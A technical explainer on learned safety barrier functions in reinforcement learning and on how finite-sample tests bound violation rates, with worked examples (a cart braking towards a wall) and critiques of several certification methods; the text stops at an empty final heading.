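# Do probabilistic guarantees on learned safety barriers ensure safety in reinforcement learning?

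## What a safety barrier is and how it is learned

A safety barrier is a function that assigns a number to every state of a controlled system, such as a car's speed and its distance to the car ahead. The number is zero or higher in states where the system can still be kept out of danger, and negative in all others. If the number can never fall below zero, the system stays safe, and an engineer can prove this without simulating every possible future. Control theorists have proved safety this way for vehicles, robots and aircraft since the 2000s.

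Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called the policy, by trial and error. At each time step, the system is in a state x, the policy chooses an action u, and a transition takes the system to its next state. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward. A run is one episode, from an initial state to a fixed horizon of T steps. A violation occurs when a run enters a state that the safety specification forbids.

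Engineers often cannot derive a barrier for such a system by hand, because their equations are not accurate enough or the system has too many dimensions. They then train a neural network to serve as the barrier and check it on a finite set of examples. This check can show with high confidence that violations are rare, which is a weaker guarantee than a proof that they never happen. The original safety requirement determines how much safety this guarantee provides.

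### Never, rarely, or little on average

The strictest requirement is that no violation ever occurs. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) defines a cost c that is positive in forbidden states and zero elsewhere, and requires the probability that a run ever meets a positive cost to be exactly zero. This requirement is intended for robots that work near people, where a single collision is a failure.

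A weaker requirement tolerates violations but limits how many runs contain one. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state it as

P(the state is in the safe set at every step of the run) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here ε is a violation rate for runs. At ε = 0.001, an operator who makes 1,000 runs a day should expect about one run with a violation every day.

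Most of the safe reinforcement learning literature uses a third requirement, which limits the average cost. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, which has states, actions, random transitions, a reward, and a cost whose expected total over a run must stay below a threshold d. This works for battery drain or wear, where good runs can offset bad ones, but poorly for collisions. Wagner and colleagues point out that a common threshold in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated benchmark tasks, is 25. A policy meets that threshold if every run costs 25, but also if one run in forty costs 1,000 and the rest cost nothing. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adopts the expected-cost definition, includes an explicit warning that it does not bound the cost of every run.

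A limit on expected cost can guarantee the same limit on the probability of a violation, but not the reverse. Suppose each step in a forbidden state costs 1, without discounting. Any run with a violation then costs at least 1, so the probability of a violation cannot exceed the expected cost. An expected cost below 0.01 therefore means that fewer than 1% of runs contain a violation. But if 1% of runs contain a violation and each of those has 50 steps in forbidden states, the expected cost is 0.5. Mestres and colleagues likewise note that a constraint on a suitable cost can imply the probabilistic constraint without being equivalent to it. The two constraints are equivalent when the limit is zero. Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of zero means that the probability of a violation is also zero.

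There are also intermediate versions. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes one in which the total cost of a run must stay below a threshold with probability 1. This version doesn't average over runs, but it still permits some cost within each run.

A second probability often appears alongside these and is easily mistaken for ε. In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) distinguish the randomness of the system, which makes some runs go worse than others, from the randomness of the data used to infer a guarantee. The confidence, 1 − β, is the probability, over the random draw of the data, that the stated bound is true. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, holds with high probability over learning and model sampling, but it limits only the average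 cost, and raising the confidence to 99.9999% would not make it a limit on every run.

### The barrier certificate

Barriers aim at the strictest requirement. Fix a policy π, so that the system moves from x to F(x) = f(x, π(x)), where f is the transition rule, for now without randomness. Let X₀ be the set of states in which a run may start and Xᵤ the set of forbidden states. A function h is a barrier certificate for this closed loop if

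1. h(x) ≥ 0 for every x in X₀;
2. h(x) < 0 for every x in Xᵤ;
3. h(F(x)) ≥ 0 for every x with h(x) ≥ 0.

The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the barrier region. Condition 3 is the one-step condition: from inside the region, the next state is inside it too. (Many papers use the opposite sign, with unsafe states positive.)

A short induction proves that no run reaches a forbidden state. A run starts in X₀, so by condition 1 its first state lies in the barrier region. If its state at step k lies in the region, then by condition 3 so does its state at step k + 1. Every state of the run therefore lies in the region, and by condition 2 none of them is forbidden. The barrier region is called forward invariant because a run that starts in it never leaves.

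The induction reduces a question about infinitely many long runs to a question about single steps, and it works for any horizon. However, it requires condition 3 to hold at every state the condition covers. If the condition fails at one state, the induction fails for each run that passes through that state, even if h satisfies the condition everywhere else.

Samari and colleagues give a variant that lets h fall slightly at each step. They set B = −h and require that B be at most η on the initial set, be at least γ on the unsafe set, and grow by no more than c in any step. After k steps B is at most η + kc, so a run stays safe as long as its horizon T is shorter than (γ − η)/c. With η = 0, γ = 1 and c = 0.001, the certificate covers runs of fewer than 1,000 steps. The growth limit must still hold at every state.

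Failure to find a certificate does not show whether the system is safe, since the conditions are sufficient for safety and the search may have missed a valid function. When transitions are random, the one-step condition usually holds only on average, and the certificate then bounds the exit probability.

### From a certificate to a filter

A barrier certificate is used to check a fixed policy, while a control barrier function is used to identify which actions keep the state in the barrier region. In discrete time, Samari and colleagues require that each state have some action u with h(f(x, u)) ≥ ρ·h(x), for a constant ρ between 0 and 1. Under such actions, a positive margin h can shrink by at most a fixed fraction per step, so it never becomes negative.

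The continuous-time version is the better known. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, consider systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where the dot marks a rate of change and f now describes how the state drifts when the input is zero. The function h is a control barrier function if every state in a domain that contains the barrier region has an allowed action u with

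ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0, where ḣ(x, u) = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u).

Here ∇h is the gradient of h, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = λh for a positive constant λ, which makes the condition ḣ ≥ −λh. Integrating this gives h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−λt), so h never becomes negative if it starts at or above zero. The system may approach the boundary quickly from far away, but it must slow down as it gets closer, and h may not decrease once it reaches zero. Earlier work had required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the region, which forbids even harmless approaches to the boundary. Ames and colleagues proved that a policy makes the region forward invariant if it satisfies their condition and its action varies smoothly enough with the state (Lipschitz continuously). They also showed that if a closed and bounded region is forward invariant, its h satisfies the condition for some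 α.

Because u enters the condition linearly, a computer can enforce it many times a second. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, write the usual safety filter as

choose u to minimise ‖u − π(x)‖, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

With the distance squared, this is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that can be solved quickly and reliably. The filter leaves the policy's proposed action unchanged if it satisfies the constraint, and otherwise substitutes the nearest action that does. The policy can then be trained for reward alone, provided that h is valid and an admissible action exists. Sometimes no such action exists. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies how conflicts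 between safety constraints and actuator limits leave the program without a solution.

### A cart and a wall

For example, a cart rolls towards a wall. Its state is the gap d in metres and the speed v in metres per second, and its action u is an acceleration between −5 (full braking) and +2 metres per second squared. The brakes can stop the cart but cannot push it backwards. States with d < 0 are forbidden.

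Using the gap itself as the barrier, h = d, does not work. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain u, so the filter's choice of u cannot affect whether the condition holds. At a gap of 1 metre and a speed of 10, for example, h is positive even though the cart is about to crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety filters, describes the same problem. The input must appear in the first derivative of the barrier, and without it even unlimited actuation does not help.

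Ames and colleagues solve a similar problem in lane keeping, where a car must stay within 0.9 metres of the lane's centre, by subtracting the distance that the car still covers while it brings its sideways motion to rest. For the cart, that distance is v²/(2·5), so

h = d − v²/10, and ḣ = −v − (v/5)u.

Under full braking (u = −5), the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so ḣ = 0. An admissible action therefore exists everywhere in the barrier region. With λ = 1, the filter's constraint becomes u ≤ −5 + 5h/v. The table shows what happens at 10 metres per second when the policy proposes an acceleration of +2.

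| Gap d (m) | h | Largest admissible u | Action after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | +5 | +2, as proposed |
| 14 | 4 | −3 | −3 |
| 10 | 0 | −5 | −5, full braking |
| 9 | −1 | −5.5 | none within the limits |

In the last row, the cart is 9 metres from the wall and not yet in a forbidden state, but it needs 10 metres to stop. A barrier has to exclude such states as well as the forbidden ones.

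One bad step can make h negative. Suppose the gap is 10.5 metres, so that h = 0.5, and the cart accelerates at +2 for a tenth of a second. It is then 9.49 metres away at 10.2 metres per second, with h at about −0.9. Even if it brakes fully from that moment, it hits the wall about a second and a half later at 3 metres per second. Once the one-step condition has failed, the cart can no longer avoid the violation.

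The barrier also depends on the actuator limits. In their adaptive cruise control example, Ames and colleagues first used a barrier that kept a following time of 1.8 seconds and put no limit on wheel force. The simulated car kept its distance but exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration and braking. They then derived new barriers from the braking the car was allowed to use.

### Training a neural barrier

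The cart's stopping distance comes from school physics, but there is rarely such a formula for a quadrotor or a walking robot. The main algebraic method, sum-of-squares programming, searches for polynomial barriers, but it is practical only in low dimensions (Tayal, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *CP-NCBF*). The barrier can instead be a neural network h with adjustable parameters θ, which can take many more shapes.

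Training turns each barrier condition into a penalty. Yang and Sibai use three sets of samples: states labelled safe, states labelled unsafe, and pairs of a state and an action that lead from a safe state to a safe state. Their loss has the form

L(θ) = w₁ Σ max(0, m₁ − h(x)) over safe states
 + w₂ Σ max(0, m₂ + h(x)) over unsafe states
 + w₃ Σ max(0, m₃ − ḣ(x, u) − λh(x)) over safe pairs.

The weights w set the relative importance of the terms, and the margins m make the conditions slightly stricter. If a safe state has h = 0.3 and the margin is 0.5, that state adds 0.2 to its sum, and the training algorithm changes θ to raise h there. A sample that meets its condition by at least the margin adds nothing.

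Some dangers, such as tailgating, are hard to write down, which makes it hard to label states. Yang and Sibai therefore train a second network on expert demonstrations to label them. In four simulated environments, the resulting barriers performed about as well as ones trained on true labels. However, labelling errors pass into the barrier, and its loss does not reveal them.

Tayal and colleagues write the same task as an optimisation problem. They define ψ as the largest amount by which any of the three conditions fails at any state, so the barrier is valid if ψ ≤ 0. A continuous state space has infinitely many states, so the problem has infinitely many constraints. To make it computable, they impose the constraints only at N sampled states, which no longer guarantees that the conditions hold at the other states.

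The cart shows how a learned barrier can be wrong in regions without samples. Suppose that training produces h = d − v²/20, which assumes brakes twice as strong as the real ones. Suppose also that the safe samples, recorded while the cart coasted or braked, have gaps between 20 and 100 metres and speeds up to 12 metres per second, and that the unsafe samples lie at least 1 metre beyond the wall. With λ = 1 and all margins at 0.5, every penalty is zero, so the training loss is zero too. Yet at a gap of 7 metres and a speed of 10 metres per second, h = 2, which is well inside the barrier region, while the real cart hits the wall at about 5.5 metres per second even under full braking. The training data had no samples from that part of the state space, so the penalties did not reflect the error.

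Once the loss is zero, more training on the same data changes nothing. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ordinary loss cannot guarantee safety because it evaluates the network at only finitely many points. Random dynamics add another error. The barrier condition concerns the average over a state's possible successors, but the training penalty in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses only one sampled successor per state, which biases the estimate. The paper therefore does not treat its trained barrier as a valid certificate.

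Zero loss can amount to a proof when the loss covers whole sets of states. Kranzlmüller and colleagues compute bounds on the network's output over entire regions and penalise the worst value that the bounds allow. Zero loss can also amount to a proof when the system has special structure, such as monotonicity. In a monotone system, if one starting state is at least as large as another in every coordinate, its run stays at least as large. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) shows that, for these systems, certain losses on monotone networks certify safety when they reach zero. Most neural barriers in reinforcement learning are trained without a loss that covers whole sets of states, and on systems without such structure.

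### Between the data and a safe deployment

The usual remedy for these barriers begins with a test on fresh samples of states. The test establishes, with confidence 1 − β, that the one-step condition fails on at most a fraction ε of states, weighted by the distribution the tester sampled from. For the faulty barrier above, no available action satisfies the condition in about 3% of the states with gaps from 0 to 100 metres and speeds from 0 to 12. A uniform sample of reasonable size would probably reveal this. A defect a thousand times smaller could easily be missed, and Samari and colleagues caution that guarantees of this kind cannot exclude rare but critical violations.

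A small violation rate for states does not by itself give a small violation rate for runs, because a run does not draw its states at random. Each run of a deployed system visits hundreds or thousands of states in an order determined by the dynamics. With the filter on, the cart can leave the faulty barrier region only through the 3% of states where no action works, so a policy that tends to drive fast towards the wall will visit those states far more often than 3% of the time.

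The samples also usually come from a simulator. If the real brakes slow the cart at 4 metres per second squared and the simulated brakes at 5, the real cart needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, while the simulated cart needs 10 metres. A barrier that is correct for the simulated cart then classifies a 12-metre gap at that speed as safe, but the real cart would hit the wall.

Each time reinforcement learning updates the policy π, it creates a new closed-loop system F(x) = f(x, π(x)) that the old barrier certificate does not cover. The condition for a control barrier function depends on the available actions rather than the policy, so a policy update does not change it. But if the test samples came from runs of the old policy, the measured failure rate reflects the states that policy visited, and an updated policy may visit different ones.

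## How a finite sample yields a bound on violations

The simplest test of a learned barrier takes place after training. A tester draws N states independently from a fixed distribution and checks the one-step condition at each. If failures were common, the condition would be very unlikely to hold at all N states. A test with no failures therefore gives a bound on how common failures can be, but it does not show that the condition holds everywhere.

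### The simplest bound

Let p be the unknown probability that a new state from the same distribution fails the condition. One state passes with probability 1 − p, and N independent states all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. If p were larger than ε, a clean test would have a probability below (1 − ε)^N. The tester chooses a small β, sets

(1 − ε)^N = β,

and solves for the violation rate:

ε = 1 − β^(1/N) ≈ ln(1/β)/N.

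For β = 0.00001, ln(1/β) is about 11.5. If a test on 10,000 states finds no violations, the violation rate is therefore at most about 0.12%, with 99.999% confidence. To certify a rate of at most one in a million at the same confidence, the tester needs about 11.5 million samples with no violations.

| Violation rate ε | Samples for 99% confidence | Samples for 99.999% confidence | Samples for 99.9999999% confidence |
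|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 460 | 1,150 | 2,100 |
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 11,500 | 20,700 |
| 0.0001% | 4.6 million | 11.5 million | 20.7 million |

The number of samples needed depends only on the logarithm of β, the chance of a misleading test, so reducing β from 1% to one in a billion takes just 4.5 times as many samples. But lowering the bound on the violation rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

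The 99.999% confidence describes how reliable the test is, not the share of states that pass. Suppose that a barrier fails at slightly more than 0.12% of states, and that 100,000 testers each draw their own 10,000 states. On average, no more than one of them will see no failures and wrongly announce that the barrier fails at no more than 0.12% of states.

A test with some failures also gives a bound. If k of the N samples fail, ε solves

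Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) = β, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer when the true rate is ε. With ten failures in 10,000 samples, the observed rate is 0.1%, and the bound at 99.999% confidence is about 0.31%.

These formulas require the barrier to be final before the tester draws the samples. Retraining the barrier until it passes a test breaks this condition. The formulas also require independent samples. Consecutive states of a run depend on each other, so ten runs of 1,000 steps do not count as 10,000 samples. Samari and colleagues point out that each sample should come from its own run, and that these methods suit simulators best because so many runs are slow and costly on a physical system.

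The same arithmetic applies if each sample is a whole run and a failure is a violation during that run. ε is then a violation rate for runs, and the tester does not need a barrier. But runs take longer to collect than states. A robot whose runs last ten seconds would have to operate continuously for more than three and a half years without a violation to certify a rate of one in a million at 99.999% confidence.

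### When the samples also shape the barrier

Designers don't always have separate test samples, and they often want to use all their data to construct the barrier. In that case they can't apply the simplest bound, because the barrier is constructed to pass on its training samples. The scenario approach corrects for this.

Suppose a cart's brakes vary from run to run. An engineer records N stopping distances and sets the safety margin to the largest, so a single sample determines the margin. For a continuous distribution, the probability that more than a fraction ε of future stopping distances exceed the margin is (1 − ε)^N, the same as in the simplest test. If the engineer instead chooses the shortest interval that contains all the samples, two samples determine it, and the probability that more than a fraction ε of future distances fall outside it rises to (1 − ε)^N + Nε(1 − ε)^(N−1).

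The general theorem covers convex problems with m adjustable parameters. A constraint is convex if, whenever two settings of the parameters satisfy it, every setting on the straight line between them does too. At most m of the N samples would change the best solution if removed individually. The bound is the same as for a separate test in which m − 1 of N fresh samples failed. With m = 5, N = 10,000 and β = 0.00001, ε is about 0.21%, compared with 0.12% for a separate test with no failures.

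A single unusual sample can force a poor solution, for example a safety margin so large that the cart hardly moves. Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, therefore let the designer remove k of the N samples and solve the problem with the rest. The violation rate of the solution is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, if

C(k+m−1, k) · Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to k + m − 1.

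The sum treats the removed samples as failures. The factor in front accounts for the designer's freedom to choose which samples to remove after seeing them all. The preprint *Chance-constrained optimization via randomization* (2008) explains that the result holds for any removal method, including a fast greedy one, as long as the constraints are convex.

### PAS: scoring a trained policy

Singh and Easwaran (2024), in *PAS* ("probably approximate safety"), applied this theorem to trained reinforcement learning policies. Each sample is a whole run, in which a simulator draws an initial state and follows the policy to the horizon. This makes ε a violation rate for runs, under the distribution that this policy produces in this simulator. The simulator also returns a cost at each step. The method needs neither the system's equations nor a list of forbidden states.

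The algorithm has four steps:

1. Generate N runs and add up the discounted costs of each.
2. Remove the k runs whose total cost exceeds a threshold.
3. Fit a linear barrier h(x) = w·x + b to the remaining runs. In each iteration, look at the sampled states inside the barrier region, find the successor with the lowest h outside it, and change w and b to raise h there.
4. Return the barrier region and a safety score 1 − ε.

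With L = ln(1/β), the score uses the formula

ε = (k + L + √(L² + 2kL)) / N.

If no run exceeds the threshold, ε is 2L/N, twice the simplest bound. With 10,000 runs and β = 0.00001, ε is about 0.23%, so no policy can score above 0.998.

Singh and Easwaran tested the method in three simulated environments. An agent must reach a goal without crossing an elliptical region, a car must climb a hill without rolling too far back, and a cart must balance a pole while staying near the centre of its track. In each environment they trained two policies, calling the one trained for longer safe and the other unsafe. With 10,000 runs and a cost threshold of 20, the unsafe policies scored 0.333, 0.303 and 0.141. The table gives the results for the safe policies. The number of removed runs follows from the score and the formula, and the last column gives the left side of Campi and Garatti's inequality, which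 should be at most 0.00001.

| Environment | Score | Runs removed (approx.) | Sampled barrier-region states inside the forbidden region | Left side of the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.997 | 4 | 2,431 | 0.0001 |
| Mountain car | 0.824 | 1,560 | 9,433 | 0.00008 |
| Cart and pole | 0.984 | 100 | 783 | 0.00002 |

With a score of 0.997, fewer than 99.7% of runs may be free of violations, because a run can enter the forbidden region and still stay within the cost threshold of 20. Each step there adds 10 to the cost in the first two environments and 5 in the third, so the threshold allows two steps, or four in the third environment, and discounting can allow more. For a robot arm near a person, two steps of contact would already be an accident.

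The barrier regions also overlap the forbidden regions, as the fourth column shows. A standard barrier certificate must be negative at every forbidden state. Singh and Easwaran's definition omits this condition and requires only that the region contain the initial states and that runs never leave it. No result in the paper limits how often a new run leaves the region. The algorithm pursues the one-step condition as its objective, but the theorem bounds only how often new runs break the cost constraint.

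The closed-form ε also fails to satisfy the theorem's inequality when the algorithm removes runs. The left side exceeds β by a factor of ten in navigation, eight in the mountain car and two in the cart and pole, so the theorem would support a confidence of 99.99% for navigation, not the stated 99.999%. This error has little practical effect, because a slightly larger ε is enough to restore the stated confidence. Keeping β at 0.00001 and solving the full inequality for ε changes only the mountain car's score, from 0.824 to 0.823.

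A more serious problem is that the PAS constraint is not convex, so the theorem does not apply. The constraint adds up the costs of the states in a run that lie inside the barrier region, and a state's cost enters or leaves the total abruptly as the boundary moves across it. Suppose that a mountain-car run, without discounting, spends three steps in the forbidden region at equally spaced positions, each costing 10. A linear barrier with values 3, 1 and −1 at these positions contains the first two, and their total cost of 20 is within the threshold. A barrier with values −1, 1 and 3 contains the last two, also at a cost of 20. The average of the two barriers has the value 1 at all three positions, so it contains all of them and breaks the constraint with a cost of 30.

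The scores are still valid without convexity because costs are never negative, so the cost of a run inside any region is at most the cost of the whole run. Whether a whole run exceeds the threshold depends only on the policy and the simulator. The number of failures therefore bounds the failure rate for every possible barrier region at once. The PAS formula is the Chernoff bound, a standard approximation for that count. Solving the exact binomial equation would raise the scores slightly, to about 0.998, 0.828 and 0.985.

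PAS thus gives a valid limit on how often this policy, in this simulator, accumulates a cost above the threshold. The barrier contributes nothing to this limit, since an engineer who skipped step 3 would report the same score.

### Conformal calibration: measuring how badly the condition fails

Neural barriers fit the conditions of the scenario theorem less well than linear ones, because their training problems are not convex and they have too many parameters. A network with six inputs and two hidden layers of 128 neurons has 17,537 weights and biases. With m = 17,537 and 10,000 samples, the formula would give no bound even if the problem were convex. The usual solution is to hold back some samples from training.

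Tayal and colleagues do this in CP-NCBF, a method that trains a neural control barrier function and then calibrates it. They sample single states independently from the whole state space, which for a ground vehicle, for example, contains all headings and all positions in a square four units wide. So ε is a violation rate for states under a distribution the tester chooses, and it does not apply to whole runs.

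Each state's score is the largest amount by which any of the three barrier conditions fails there when the safety filter chooses the action. The score is zero if all three conditions hold and positive otherwise. The tester sorts the N scores from largest to smallest and takes the one in position l as the error margin q, so at most l − 1 calibration states score above q.

If a new state comes from the same distribution as the calibration states, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore exceeds the margin q with probability at most l/(N + 1), which is 0.11% for N = 10,000 and l = 11. This figure is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. With an unlucky set, q is too small and new states exceed it more often.

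To obtain a bound for the set actually drawn, Tayal and colleagues use a result by the statistician Vladimir Vovk. The probability that a new state stays within the margin varies from one calibration set to another, and it follows a beta distribution with parameters N + 1 − l and l. The bound ε holds with confidence 1 − β if

I(1 − ε; N − l + 1, l) ≤ β,

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, the cumulative probability of that distribution. This condition looks new, but I(1 − ε; N − l + 1, l) is exactly the probability of at most l − 1 failures in N independent trials with failure rate ε. It is the binomial bound from the simplest test, with l − 1 in place of k. For N = 10,000, l = 11 and β = 0.00001, it gives 0.31% where the average was 0.11%. With l = 1, it reduces to (1 − ε)^N ≤ β.

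Conformal calibration therefore needs as many samples as a pass-or-fail test, but it also gives the size of the error. If the margin q is zero, the barrier conditions hold at all but a fraction ε of states. If q is 0.05, the guarantee is only that ḣ + α(h) ≥ −0.05 at these states. Since h can still decrease when it reaches zero, a positive margin does not by itself guarantee safety.

Tayal and colleagues use this measurement to repair the network. They first train it without a margin and compute q. If q is positive, they make all conditions stricter by that amount, retrain and calibrate again, until q reaches zero or they run out of attempts. (Repeated calibration has a statistical price of its own.)

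Tayal and colleagues tested CP-NCBF on a ground vehicle that avoids an obstacle (three state variables), an aerial vehicle that must stay inside a fence (six), and a four-legged robot that avoids a moving obstacle (eight). For the ground vehicle, a barrier without calibration overlapped the unsafe region, while the CP-NCBF barrier at a 99.9% level did not. An earlier method, which covers the space with a dense grid and limits how fast the network can change between grid points, also avoided the overlap. But it needed 54 million training points, compared with 20,000 for CP-NCBF, and produced a smaller safe region. They could not run the grid method on the two larger systems because dense grids become impractical above about five dimensions.

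The grid method's guarantee is stronger, however, because it also covers the states between the samples. CP-NCBF gives up this coverage so that it can scale. Its safe region for the aerial vehicle also shrank when the level rose from 99.5% to 99.9%, so the stricter guarantee left the vehicle less room to manoeuvre.

In simulations over five random seeds, Tayal and colleagues measured safety rates close to the calibrated levels. This is encouraging, but the theorem does not predict it, because it only bounds a fraction of states. The paper gives the training-set sizes but not the number of calibration states. A 99.9% level at 99.999% confidence needs at least 11,500 calibration states, even if none of them fails.

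The method also assumes that the dynamics are known. The score depends on ḣ, which the tester computes from the system's equations. If these equations are wrong, the scores are wrong too, and more samples will not reveal the error. Tayal and colleagues name this as a limitation and plan to extend the method to unknown dynamics, which most reinforcement learning problems have.

### Separate margins for separate conditions

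A single score combines errors that may differ in size. For example, a network might separate safe from unsafe states well but get the one-step condition wrong. In *CPED-NCBFs*, MS, Dsouza and Prakash (2025) calibrate the three conditions separately for barriers learned from expert demonstrations. They draw N samples each from the safe states, the unsafe states and the states near expert runs, and compute one margin per set.

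The samples are again states, but they come from a narrower distribution than in CP-NCBF. MS and colleagues sample densely near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where errors matter most. The resulting rates cover the states in these three sets but not regions the expert never visited.

The theorem contains a small error in the confidence. It gives confidence 1 − β that all three bounds hold together, but each bound may be false with probability β, so the probability that at least one is false can be as high as 3β. A tester can correct this by using β/3 for each set. At β = 0.00001, this raises ε by about 10% in a test without failures.

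The experiments compare the calibrated margins with fixed ones. In a simulated unicycle, a wheeled robot with a position and a heading, MS and colleagues measured these safety rates over 100 runs:

| Type of margin | 1,000 training samples | 5,000 training samples | 10,000 training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 90.5% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| Calibrated | 98.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% |

Calibration helps most when data are scarce, because the network is then less accurate and receives larger margins. At 10,000 samples, the difference is less than one run in 100, which is too small to favour either method. A hundred runs are also too few to support a strong guarantee. Even if all had been safe, the upper bound on the violation rate would be about 3% at 95% confidence and 11% at 99.999%.

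### Compression: counting the runs that mattered

The same samples can also be used both to train a neural barrier and to bound its violation rate. In the stopping-distance example, one sample determined the margin, and the engineer could have deleted all the others without changing it. If a neural network's training likewise depends on only a few runs, the remaining runs can serve as a test. A compression set is a subset of the data that leads the training algorithm to exactly the same result as the full data.

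A rough version of the bound shows how this works. Suppose that c of the N runs form a compression set and that the certificate holds on all the others. If the designer had chosen these c runs in advance, the other N − c would be a clean test, and a bad certificate would pass it with probability (1 − ε)^(N−c) at most. The designer found the subset only afterwards, so the bound must allow for all C(N, c) subsets of that size and all N possible sizes:

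N · C(N, c) · (1 − ε)^(N−c) ≤ β.

With 1,000 runs, a compression set of ten and β = 0.00001, ε is about 7%. The formula does not include the number of network parameters or the dimension of the system.

Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) developed a scenario theory for decisions that does not require convexity, but finding the smallest suitable subset of samples can require solving the problem again for every candidate. In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) build a suitable subset, called the compression set, during training. At each step, their algorithm follows the gradient of the worst run already in the set. It adds another run only if that run's loss is at least as large and its gradient points in a conflicting direction.

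If the loss is still too high when training stops, the algorithm removes the runs in the compression set from the data and trains again on the rest. All removed runs count towards the final compression set, so a difficult system has a weaker bound. The bound is a tighter version of the rough one above. With a compression set of ten runs out of 1,000, it is about 3.6%.

Rickard and colleagues sample whole runs by drawing initial states independently from a distribution over the initial set and letting the system run for T steps. Their method also covers random dynamics if each run includes its own random disturbances. The result, ε, bounds the probability that the certificate's conditions fail on a new run. If the conditions hold along a run, that run is safe, so ε also bounds the violation rate for runs. Sampling runs avoids the need to derive a bound on runs from a bound on states, a step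 that CP-NCBF leaves unresolved.

The certificate also requires the function to have the right sign on the whole initial set and the whole unsafe set, a condition the sampled runs do not test. Rickard and colleagues train the function to meet this condition on a dense set of points, which requires no data from the system. Their theorem assumes that the signs are also right between these points.

The main experiments used 1,000 runs, β = 0.00001 and five repetitions. For comparison, the direct bound was also computed from the number of violations, without constructing a certificate.

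| System | Bound with certificate | Direct bound |
|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, safe | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Eight dimensions, safe | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Two dimensions, partly unsafe | 38.7% | 3.8% |

The difficulty of the problem matters more than its dimension. The eight-dimensional system has a better bound than the two-dimensional one because its initial and unsafe sets are easier to separate. Training took 0.28 seconds for the eight-dimensional system and about two hours for the safe two-dimensional system, whose runs move towards the unsafe set before turning away.

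In the third system, about 1.3% of new simulated runs entered the unsafe set. The certificate's bound of 38.7% is valid but about thirty times higher. The algorithm had to remove many runs before the loss fell far enough, and training took about nine hours, while the direct bound took a few seconds to compute.

These results leave little reason to train a certificate if the only aim is to bound the violation rate of a fixed policy. Counting failed runs directly is faster and gave a better bound in every case. Rickard and colleagues acknowledge this alternative but argue that a certificate is useful in itself and could later help to design a controller, which a count cannot do.

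The paper also compares its compression method with an earlier one that samples pairs of a state and its successor and uses limits on how fast the functions can change. For a model of an electric motor, the earlier method needed 257,149 samples to show, with 99% confidence, that every run is safe. The compression method used only 1,000 runs, but its guarantee is weaker because it allows up to 1% of runs to be unsafe, at the same confidence.

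In continuous time, even a run that passes the test may contain a violation, because a computer records the state only at certain moments. To address this, *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) requires the certificate to satisfy its rate condition with an extra margin proportional to the longest interval between recordings. To compute the margin, one needs upper limits on the system's speed and on how quickly the dynamics and the certificate's gradient can change as the state changes. The discrete-time method doesn't need these limits, and for an unknown system they would have to come from somewhere other than the sampled runs.

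## From rare failures of the condition to whole runs

The share of runs that contain a violation can be nearly equal to the share of states where the one-step condition fails. But every run can contain a violation even when the condition holds at 99.9% of states.

### A small failing set that every run reaches

Wang and Jungers (2019), in *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems*, give a name to the sets that such a test can certify. A set Z is ε almost-invariant if

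P(x lies in Z, but F(x) does not) ≤ ε.

Here F is the closed-loop transition rule, and P is the uniform distribution over the states the safety specification allows. If N sampled states all pass the one-step condition, the set is ε almost-invariant with confidence 1 − β, where (1 − ε)^N = β, as in the simplest test.

Suppose the barrier region is the interval from 0 to 1, states above 1 are forbidden, and the state rises by 0.001 at every step. From any state up to 0.999, the next state is still in the interval. The one-step condition fails only on the last 0.1% of the interval, so the interval is a 0.1% almost-invariant set. Yet every run that starts in the interval leaves it within 1,001 steps, and a run that starts at 0.4 leaves after about 600.

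If the drift is ten times slower, the condition fails on only 0.01% of the interval, and a test on 10,000 random states has a 37% chance of finding no failure. Every run still leaves the interval within about 10,000 steps.

The same failing set can also be almost harmless. Suppose instead that the state still rises by 0.001 when it is above 0.999, but otherwise halves at each step. The condition fails on the same 0.1% of the interval, but a run that starts anywhere else moves towards 0 and never reaches the failing states. The table compares the two systems when runs start at a uniformly random state.

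| Steps | Runs that have left, drifting system | Runs that have left, halving system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.1% |

A test that checks single steps from random states cannot tell these systems apart.

### A bound for runs of H steps

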